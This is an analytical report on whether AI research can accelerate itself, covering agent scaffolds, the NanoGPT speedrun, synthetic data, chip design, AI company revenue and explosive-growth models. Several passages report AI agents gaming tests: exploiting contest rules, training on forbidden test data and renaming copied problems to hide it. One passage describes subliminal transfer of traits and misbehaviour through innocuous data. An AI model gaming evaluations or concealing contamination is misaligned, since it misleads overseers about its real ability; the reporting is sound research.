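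In this model, cheaper inference adds agents but does not make them more capable. Only a better AI model or a better scaffold lets agents find improvements that were previously too hard for them, and each such advance produces a jump in progress that then fades. For progress to sustain itself without people, the improvements found after each advance must increase the agents' capability by more than the previous ones did. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' present ability, which nobody knows.

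Cunningham and Shetty note that human discoveries can create new opportunities for agents, which the model leaves out, and that frequent releases of new AI models would blend the separate jumps into fairly smooth progress. The model also assumes that agents only work alone, although much of their present value may come from helping people.

### An experiment with heavily optimised code

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of quality in the shortest time, using eight chips of a fixed type. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, reducing the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the contest's inventions, a training algorithm called Muon, cut the time by 21 percent, and developers later used it to train much larger models.

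In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of human and AI progress. Cunningham and Shetty also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check of their model. The team interviewed two leading contributors and used estimates by an AI model. It concluded that recent human improvements took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent gain in speed. People had put in about $250,000 worth of work in total.

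METR then gave six AI models the code from record 78, each with a budget of up to about $10,000 to cover running the model and its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, and most of their apparent progress disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 sped up the code by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent.

The study's main measure is the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same speed-up. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The horizon was zero for the weakest models and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, which is tiny compared with the total human effort. These figures are rough. If people needed $10,000 for each 1 percent instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400.

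The contest's maintainer judged about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas good enough to adopt. One of GPT-5.5's ideas was a faster way to load data, the kind of improvement human contributors often make. But the agents spent most of their effort adjusting settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs." Some changes only exploited the contest, for example by stopping training at the first check that reached the target score.

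The test conditions may have held the agents back. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted money, though it doubts that a better one would have raised the best speed-ups much. The starting code also included some improvements that AI had already found, so some of the easiest gains were no longer available. The newer agents' gains were still growing slowly as spending rose into the thousands of dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which are newer than the models it tested.

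Mythos Preview is a different model from those METR tested, but the starting code probably explains much of the gap between 52 times in Anthropic's test and 1.5 percent on NanoGPT. Anthropic's starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement, whereas dozens of people had already competed for two years to improve NanoGPT. A leading laboratory's core training code is probably closer to NanoGPT in this respect, but its newer, less polished code may offer gains more like those in Anthropic's test.

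### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves only one of two necessary processes, follow from a simple sum. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes and their computing costs add up, overall efficiency *A* satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Suppose the costs are equal at first and AI keeps doubling *A*₂. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 25 percent, the second by 17, the third by 10 and the fourth by 6. Each doubling improves the process by the same factor, but the process makes up less and less of the total cost. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved started near the end of such a sequence, at only about 5 percent of training time.

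A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, but other algorithms can improve much more. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the time needed to train a model to the level of the 2019 language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to bring the biggest gains where checking a result takes little computation, as with the code that runs a model or the instructions in a scaffold. They expect smaller gains in network design, where a laboratory has to train a model to test a change.

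## Data, reward signals and architectures, which help only after retraining

Better training data changes what a model knows and how it behaves, but only once somebody trains a model on it, so it takes longer to help automated researchers than a better scaffold or a faster kernel. Better graders for reinforcement learning and better architectures also require training a model first. All three, however, can improve the model itself, whose ability limits how much a scaffold can help.

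### How much progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large fraction of algorithmic progress is really better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better data as algorithmic progress and calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer."

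Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 models with Alibaba's later Qwen3 models. Their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. Qwen3 had more data, including large amounts of synthetic data (training material written by models) that closely matched the mathematics, code and exam questions used to test models. AI companies also pay doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such material, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

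The essay is based on experience in the field and, as Millidge admits, offers little detailed evidence. Millidge proposes testing where the gains come from by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same computing power.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a similar experiment. The team chose one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of design and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving to the newer design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

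Together, the newest data and design improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times that multiplying the two factors would give. The result may also not apply to the largest models. Careful filtering may matter less for them because they have room to absorb poor text, and much of the work on model design went into making huge training runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from innovations that help more as compute grows. Millidge is probably right that data matters more than the usual label suggests, but nobody has shown how much of the progress at leading laboratories data explains.

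The data improvements in the experiment came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. Developers can, for example, train a small model to predict which pages will improve a larger one. Automated researchers could do much of this work, because they can train models on two selections and compare the results. But filtering only selects from text that already exists. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of good data among the possible bottlenecks, but note a contrary argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If models improve mainly through data, the feedback loop depends on whether they can write data that teaches them something new.

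### Models that write their own training data

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tried to train the best possible small model from only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on training compute. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word. Their baseline model, trained repeatedly on the same text with carefully tuned settings, reached a loss of 3.55. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

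They then had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, and mixed the rewritten versions with the originals. The loss fell to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken about 1.48 times as much real text. The benefit had levelled off by 32 versions. Having the larger model instead insert explanations linking each part of a document to the next raised that multiple to 1.80, and the benefit showed less sign of levelling off.

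Rewriting helped the small model learn more from the same documents. But the larger model that did the rewriting had already learned from far more text, and may have passed on some of that knowledge. Kim and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gain, but training their own rewriting model from scratch would have cost too much. It matters whether the gain came from the rewriting itself or from the larger model's knowledge, because a laboratory's best model has no stronger model to learn from. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), data written by a teacher model can be up to seven times as effective as real data, but the student's performance quickly converges to the teacher's.

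A model can still improve by training on its own writing. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a short, gentle round of further training worked best on data the model had written itself, next best on data from a related model, and less well on data from stronger but unrelated models. One explanation is that such training brings out abilities the model already has. If so, it would be useful, but a laboratory could not keep getting gains this way forever.

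*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could learn without human data. Two models, a generator and a learner, start with random settings. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner practises predicting what they output when run. The generator earns a reward when a program's output would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been learning.

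The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by printing random characters, which are impossible to predict and teach nothing. With the later reward, the learner became steadily better at predicting text, images and music it had never trained on. A learner fed programs from a fixed random source improved much more slowly.

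So models can produce data that teaches them something they did not know, at least about general patterns such as copying and nesting. They can't learn facts such as the date of a battle this way, because those require data from the world. People still designed the experiment, choosing the reward after trying several and using some natural data to tune the settings. Some of the new information came from a computer running each program to find out what it would print, rather than from the generator.

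### Models that build tasks and graders

Reinforcement learning also draws information from outside the model. In the version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, a program scores each of the model's answers 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Nobody has to know how to solve the problem as long as the program can check a solution, so a model can learn methods that no teacher showed it.

A laboratory needs many such problems. According to *AutoGym* (2026), each consists of a task, an environment in which to attempt it, and a verifier that distinguishes success from failure. These are expensive for people to build, so laboratories have models build them. For example, in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), language models made working copies of real websites. Agents could practise on the copies without affecting the real sites, and a program with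 access to a copy's internal data could check whether they had succeeded.

When a model writes a whole problem in one pass, the difficulty may be wrong or the verifier unreliable. A faulty verifier can look like a hard problem, because every attempt fails in both cases. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the leading cause of these false failures was a mistake shared by the verifier and the expected answer, which made the verifier accept that answer and reject every correct one. The developers now trust a very low score only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

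Even with working verifiers, more problems do not guarantee a better model. *LegoEnv* (2026) describes training Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on 1,516 generated environments. The developers chose environments that a teacher model had solved in one to six of eight attempts, and added 220 that it had never solved. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B passed 37.6 percent of the separate test tasks. After forty training steps, its score was fluctuating between 38.3 and 41.3 percent, a gain too small to be statistically significant. Its reward on the training environments kept rising, so it was still getting better at those problems after it had stopped improving on the test tasks.

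Training may also leave unused some of the information that an environment already provides. Normally an agent working in a command terminal learns only from final success or failure. *ECHO* (2026) also trains the agent to predict what the terminal will print after each command. For two sizes of model, this nearly doubled the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, compared with the same reinforcement learning alone. The method needs no teacher, and as the agent improves, it reaches new situations that produce new text to predict.

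### Models that judge other models

No program can reliably check whether a story is good or a research plan sensible. Developers have traditionally asked people to compare answers, then trained models to produce the kind that people prefer. With AI feedback, a model compares the answers instead and scores them against written criteria.

A model that judges an agent's work need not be more capable than the agent. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), an agent learns to use software tools simulated by a language model, which also checks the agent's work. The agent starts from the same model, but only the judge sees hidden details of the task, so checking is easier than solving. A judge of research plans would have no such advantage, because nobody knows the answer yet.

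Clear criteria help where there is no hidden answer to check against. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer medical questions, with another model as judge. In the baseline, the judge gave each answer one overall score. When the judge had a checklist for each question instead, the trained model scored up to 28 percent higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice. HealthBench also uses a model with checklists to grade answers, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists.

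### New architectures and training methods

Agents can also propose changes to the network or to the way it learns. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents variations on attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. The system writes the code for a new design, trains a small model with it, compares that model with a human-designed baseline, and uses what it has learned to propose the next design. In 1,773 experiments, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours, it found 106 designs that beat the baseline.

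All of them were variations within a family of designs that people had chosen. With so many candidates, some may have won by chance. A laboratory would still have to test whether any of them work in large models.

Owen and Bye gave agents the more open-ended problem of inventing a post-training method as good as the human-designed SDPO. They found early evidence that AI cannot yet automate this kind of research.

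The two results are consistent if agents are better at searching a space people have defined than at finding a new one. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, draws a similar distinction in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. In the late 2010s, researchers had high hopes for AutoML, software that searches for good network designs and settings, but it never changed Lambert's work. Lambert expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did. But Lambert doesn't expect them to replace the best researchers soon, because those researchers make many ideas work together, while an automated search usually optimizes a single score.

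### Agents that post-train a model themselves

Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents a larger part of the job. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a test to improve it on, one GPU and ten hours. It had internet access but no starter code or training data, so it had to choose a method, find data, write the training program and deal with failures. The agents were not allowed to train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four models and seven tests made 28 combinations.

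In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B model to write short programs. Claude assembled about 203,000 training examples, but the training ran out of time after almost six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again, then fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test from running. After a final round with 30,000 examples, Gemma solved 37.3 percent of the test problems, up from zero.

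The small models averaged 7.5 percent across the tests before training. The best agent of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2 percent, while versions post-trained by the companies that made the models scored 51.1 percent. But adding a few worked examples to the prompt, without any training, reached 18.1 percent, so much of the early gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

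Newer agents do much better than that. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own system reached 39.0 percent with GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7 in an ordinary scaffold. Agents in the ordinary scaffold tended to pick supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then adjust its details for the rest of the run. *TrainExplorer* gives its agents a library of methods from more than 300 papers and has them change one component at a time. Its agents switched strategy 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 9.5 percent in the ordinary scaffold. The better scaffold, which a laboratory can use immediately, improved the agents' ability to train other models.

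The table shows *TrainExplorer*'s average score on each test.

| Test | Who or what grades it | Before training (%) | *TrainExplorer* (%) | Companies' versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | Automatic check | 1.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | Automatic check | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Short programs | Automatic check | 12.8 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | Automatic check | 8.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
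| Competition mathematics | Automatic check | 1.7 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Health advice | AI judge | 9.5 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | AI judge | 1.3 | 34.7 | 70.2 |

On four of the five automatically checked tests, the agents closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the untrained models and the companies' versions, compared with about 63 percent in health advice and half in creative writing. Automatic checking helps, but it wasn't enough on the fifth test, competition mathematics. The agents closed only about a third of the gap there, perhaps because a small model solves too few of these problems for reinforcement learning to build on.

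Beating a company on one test is also much easier than matching its product. An agent can spend all ten hours on function calling, while the company needs a model that can also converse, write and refuse dangerous requests. According to Interconnects, more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially when developers must avoid damaging the model's other abilities. The generated environments in *LegoEnv* caused that kind of damage. Every training task required an action, and after supervised training on them, two weaker models became five to eight points worse at recognising requests that called for none.

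### Faults that pass into the next model

An automated AI researcher that makes a mistake in its successor's training data can produce a worse researcher, which may then prepare the data for the model after it. Biology differs in this respect, because a biologist who misreads an experiment may publish a wrong result but doesn't become worse at biology through the error.

Some mistakes make a model look better than it is. An AI judge in Rank and colleagues' study flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, for using forbidden data in 12 of 84 runs. In one case it copied test problems and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions from the science test and repeated them ten times. A laboratory that did not notice could choose such a model as its next researcher because of a score that poorly measures its ability.

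Another fault builds up when each model trains on the previous one's output. Suppose one document in a thousand is in a rare dialect, and a model trained on such documents writes 1,000 new ones in the same proportions. The chance that none of them is in the dialect is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens and the next model trains only on those documents, it cannot learn the dialect, and neither can any model trained only on its output. Researchers use the term model collapse for this kind of decline, in which rare material disappears and errors can accumulate.

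Keeping the original documents prevents this loss, because every new model then sees the dialect again. Kim and colleagues kept real text in the mix and tuned its proportion, and their model improved as they added more rewritten versions. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* points out that the experiments that found collapse mostly ran for many generations or replaced the real data. Models also need fresh data from people, experiments or working software to learn about anything that happened after the old text was written. Filtering out wrong answers does not prevent the loss, because a filter cannot restore what the model has stopped producing.

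Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed any output that did not fit the format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before this training. In another experiment, number sequences from a model trained to misbehave made a model trained on them misbehave too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

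The effect generally failed when the two models came from different originals. This seems to be because, when two models start from the same settings, training one to imitate any output of the other pulls its settings towards the other's, including those behind unrelated traits. Reading the data therefore cannot rule out a hidden fault. The risk is greatest for a laboratory that post-trains a new version of a model on data from the previous version, but *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* found data from a related model more useful than data from stronger, unrelated models.

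## Slower loops through computer chips and revenue

Better software lets a laboratory do more with the chips it has. AI can also help engineers design better chips, which then run more AI research, and it earns money that the laboratory can spend on more chips, data and staff. Both processes depend on factories and markets, so they take longer than building a new scaffold or retraining a model.

### Arranging the parts of a chip

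To design a chip, engineers first describe in code what it should do, and software turns that code into a network of circuits. Engineers then decide where the largest blocks of circuitry go, a step called floorplanning. Connected blocks should sit close together, because long wires waste power and delay signals. Once the design passes its checks, they send it to a factory, a milestone called tape-out.

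AlphaChip, a Google system from 2020, does floorplanning, which means arranging the components on a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares the task to a game. AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward based on the quality of the finished layout. It practises on blocks from older chips before it works on a new chip. It produces a layout in hours, while engineers needed weeks or months.

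Google has used these layouts in several generations of the TPU, its own AI chip, which runs Gemini models. For the TPU v5e, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks and shortened the wires by 3.2 percent compared with layouts by human experts. For Trillium, a later generation, it placed 25 blocks and shortened the wires by 6.2 percent, as The Decoder reports. AlphaChip's developers write in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that even after it had overtaken the experts on these measures, they worked for a long time to win the TPU team's trust. They thought the caution was reasonable because the team had to deliver the chip and couldn't take unnecessary risks.

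Other researchers dispute how good AlphaChip is. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), since revised, found no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025. It also compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Simulated annealing produced better layouts with far less computation, both when AlphaChip was trained from scratch and when the version Google released was fine-tuned. Google's willingness to manufacture AlphaChip's layouts is good evidence that they work. But Google compared them with layouts made by people, so an older search program might have saved as much wire, in which case the gain owed little to progress in AI.

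AlphaChip is also a specialised network, so a better Gemini model does not improve its floorplanning. AlphaEvolve, a code-improving agent that runs on Gemini, comes closer to a complete loop. In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had proposed a counterintuitive circuit that engineers built into the next generation of TPUs. Those TPUs can run later Gemini models.

### Designing a whole chip

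In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave AI agents a much larger job, which was to design a chip from a research paper on TurboQuant, a way of compressing the numbers that a language model keeps in memory while it runs. In 80 hours, without human help, the agents designed VerTQ, a chip for running language models that has TurboQuant built into its circuits and contains 5,129 arithmetic units. The December 2025 version of the system took 12 hours to build a simple processor. The new version handles tasks 80 times as large, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to a better scaffold and the stronger models released in April.

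The team tested VerTQ on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after it leaves the factory. This shows the design can run, but a commercial chip must also be manufactured successfully and beat its competitors on cost and power. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in physical design, the stage that includes floorplanning, and found that they did much better on concepts than on carrying out the work with real design tools. According to the survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), researchers have rarely evaluated such methods on AI chips, and it is largely unknown how well they would work on the memory systems of real training hardware.

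OpenAI worked with the chip company Broadcom to take its first chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out in nine months (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI believes this was the fastest development of any advanced, high-performance custom chip. Its models sped up parts of the design, but so did Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers. The announcement gives no estimate of how many months the models saved.

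### What Moore's law shows

Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades, so chips are the best precedent for a technology that helps build its own successors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If better chips had improved design tools enough, the doublings should have come faster and faster, or the industry should have needed fewer people to maintain the pace.

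In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Each researcher's productivity fell by about 7 percent a year, and the industry kept doubling density every two years only by hiring more researchers.

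This is strong evidence that a feedback loop can run for half a century without progress accelerating by itself. But the same figures show that chip research got harder slowly compared with how much chips improved. Over the 43 years to 2014, density doubled about 21 times and research effort about four times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of density.

If AI systems design chips, better chips increase the supply of designers, because the same money runs more copies. Human designers had to come from universities and other industries, so better chips did not increase their number. With AI designers, each improvement would give chip research far more workers than it needed to find the next one, provided that those workers could do everything the human researchers did.

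That condition is hard to meet. New generations of chips depend on new materials and manufacturing equipment as well as clever layouts. Engineers have to process and measure real wafers, the thin discs of silicon on which factories make chips, and this is more like the work of the materials laboratory in Berkeley than like programming. Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of computing power, since doubling it does not always double the useful work a chip can do.

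### Revenue that buys more researchers

The second route is through revenue, and it doesn't depend on AI helping to design chips. OpenAI describes it as a flywheel in which better models lead to better products, which bring in customers and revenue for the next generation of infrastructure.

In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same period (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), or about 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Some of that computing power served customers, so only part of the spending fed back into research.

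Revenue has not grown in step with the cost of compute. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), but in the third quarter the figure fell to $1.72. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic blamed the accompanying fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than compute arranged in advance.

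Investors also provide much of the money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from them (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), whereas its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for computing capacity, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. The $630 billion equals more than nine years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, so the contracts make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. The revenue loop can therefore run faster than actual sales would allow for as long as investors expect future sales, and it could slow abruptly if they stop expecting them.

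Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to connect the two kinds of feedback. In this reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

Biology has a revenue loop too, since a drug company can spend the profits from one medicine on the search for another. But a drug company has to find and hire more chemists, while an AI company can run more copies of its best automated researcher if there are chips to rent. The supply of chips therefore limits the revenue loop, and the loop through chips could help ease that limit.

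### A condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one economic model. Growth is "explosive" in this model if its rate keeps rising. For example, annual growth of 3 percent, then 4, then 6 would be explosive if the pattern continued, but steady growth of 3 percent a year would not.

In the model, research in one field can raise the productivity of research in others. Better software and better chips both increase the amount of research that machines can do, and machines can work on both. Leaving money aside for the moment, and holding the number of human researchers fixed, growth is explosive if

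*f*ₛ/*β*ₛ + *f*ₕ/*β*ₕ > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- *f*ₛ is the share of software research that machines do, from 0 to 1.
- *f*ₕ is the same share for hardware research.
- *β*ₛ measures how quickly software research gets harder. After software has improved by 1 percent, research effort must rise by *β*ₛ percent to keep progress going at the same rate.
- *β*ₕ is the same measure for hardware.

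To see where the condition comes from, suppose that better software and chips increase the work machines can do by 1 percent. If machines do a fifth of hardware research, total hardware research effort rises by about 0.2 percent. Dividing by *β*ₕ gives the further improvement in hardware that this extra effort can support without progress slowing down. The same calculation for software gives the further improvement in software. If the two add up to more than 1 percent, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

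*β*ₛ is estimated at about 1 and *β*ₕ at about 0.2. The history of Moore's law also gives 0.2 for hardware, since research effort rose by about 7 percent a year while transistor density rose by about 35 percent, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. The table applies the condition to several degrees of automation.

| Research that machines do | Software term | Hardware term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, no hardware research | 1/1 = 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
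| No software research, 20% of hardware research | 0 | 0.2/0.2 = 1 | 1.00 |
| 17% of both | 0.17/1 = 0.17 | 0.17/0.2 = 0.85 | 1.02 |
| All software research, 5% of hardware research | 1/1 = 1 | 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 | 1.25 |

Fully automating software research alone reaches exactly the threshold at which progress continues at a steady percentage rate. A slightly different estimate of *β*ₛ would put it above or below that threshold. Automating a fifth of hardware research also reaches the threshold, because hardware research gets harder much more slowly than software research. Automating 17 percent of both brings the sum to just over 1.

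*f* measures how much research speeds up when more machine work is applied to it. Software has long done much of the work of chip design, such as placing billions of transistors. But giving a layout program twice as many computers may improve the layout only slightly, and it does not produce a new manufacturing process. For most of the history of Moore's law, *f*ₕ was therefore probably well below the share of steps that software performed. It could have been below a fifth, which would explain why there was no explosion.

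The precedent also suggests that the threshold may be higher than 20 percent. The value of 0.2 is based on growth in research spending, measured in wages, so it mostly leaves out the enormous growth in what each computer could do. Suppose machines had already supplied a tenth of the research effort, in the model's sense, and their capacity grew by 35 percent a year along with density. Total effort would then have grown by about 9.8 percent a year (nine-tenths of 7 plus one-tenth of 35), and *β*ₕ would be 0.28. Machines would now have to do 28 percent of hardware research to reach the threshold, and doing 17 percent of the research in both fields would fall well short of it.

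### Money and bottlenecks in the model

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. AI can raise output by helping with research in the rest of the economy, but diminishing returns are much steeper there, with a *β* of about 3.1. If machines do 5 percent of that research, and each 1 percent gain in productivity leads to 1 percent more chips, this adds only 0.05/3.1, or about 0.016, to the sum. AI also raises output directly by doing ordinary work, such as customer service or accounting.

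In the paper's simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in the other sectors. When calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which its equations give infinite output. Since infinite output is impossible, the result means that growth would become extremely fast within those six years unless something outside the model slowed it. Physical limits would eventually slow it, and manufacturing delays might do so earlier.

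The assumption about software is the largest, since by Anthropic's own count Claude leads only about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. The assumption about hardware matters too, because if software were fully automated and nothing else were automated at all, the sum would be 1 and growth would not be explosive.

The condition also assumes that more work on the automated tasks can partly make up for slow progress on the rest. If machines do a fifth of the research and their numbers grow 1,000-fold, total research effort in the model rises by a factor of 1,000 to the power of 0.2, or about four. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, each project would speed up by a factor of at most 1.25, even if the automated fifth became instantaneous.

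Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds under bottlenecks of this kind if further tasks are automated fast enough. Under strict bottlenecks, machines therefore have to go beyond 17 or 20 percent and keep taking over the tasks that hold up the rest. In chip research those tasks include running experiments in a factory, which better language models cannot do without robots or people.

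### Forethought's three loops

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the same feedback into three loops. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), it assumes that AI has fully automated the work in each loop and asks whether progress would then speed up. The software loop covers everything that improves AI without better chips or more of them. The chip-technology loop covers research and design at companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the equipment maker ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and chips.

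For each loop, *r* is the number of times output doubles when total research input doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Forethought's example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million but about 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land and invent better ways to farm it, so each doubling of the population more than doubled what it could produce.

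For a fully automated field, *r* is roughly 1 divided by *β*. Forethought therefore starts with an *r* of about 5 for chip technology, based on the Moore's law figures. It lowers this to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles the estimate to 6, because better chips also let a laboratory train more capable models, and reduces it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will run out. Finally, it lowers the estimate further, by an unspecified amount, because experts expect current chip technology to approach physical limits.

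If robots can do all the work of building robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. This makes *r* about 1 for the production loop, even if nobody invents anything. Any improvement in the robots raises *r*. Scarce raw materials could lower it, although innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity.

| Loop | *r* | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself |
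|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Robustly above 1 | About 80% |

These percentages are judgements from a self-described rough note. If the estimates of *r* for chips were certain, the chances would be close to 100 percent, so much of the doubt is about whether the estimates and the model behind them are right. When loops work together, Forethought adds their values of *r*. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent for software and chip technology combined and 90 percent for all three loops. Combining loops doesn't raise the chances more because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, both chip loops weaken if extra computing power stops making AI more capable.

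The agreement between the note and the economic model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the note draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, two of the model's four authors, and cites earlier estimates by a third, Tom Davidson. The note's percentages leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so Forethought thinks the real chance of acceleration is lower. Those obstacles may matter most for the production loop, which has the highest odds of the three loops but requires land, electricity, raw materials and permission to build.

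## How long each loop takes, from hours to years

Cycle time is how long one cycle of a feedback loop takes. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models it mathematically as a delay in the feedback. A cycle has up to five stages: finding the idea, testing it, training a model or building hardware, evaluating the result, and putting it to use. A new scaffold can go through all of them in a day, while a new chip factory takes years.

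### Improvements that need no training

The Darwin Gödel Machine ran 80 rounds in two weeks, or about one every four hours, and testing probably took most of that time. A laboratory could use a single successful edit the same day, but the system's full gain on SWE-bench took two weeks.

Improving a kernel takes somewhat longer, from hours with KernelEvolve to days with AlphaEvolve. Engineers can check a new kernel quickly because it has to produce the same results as the old one, and they can then use it in the next job that starts. These times leave out the initial work of building the automatic tests, which a laboratory then reuses.

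### Why release dates mislead

Companies release models more often than they pretrain them. Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each had needed its own three-month pretraining run, Google would have had to do four runs at once. Google announced one pretraining run on July 21, according to the software vendor MindStudio's blog. Two days later, Google told investors that Gemini 4 would have a significantly larger base model. Judging from these dates, several of the releases probably share a pretrained base and differ in their later training.

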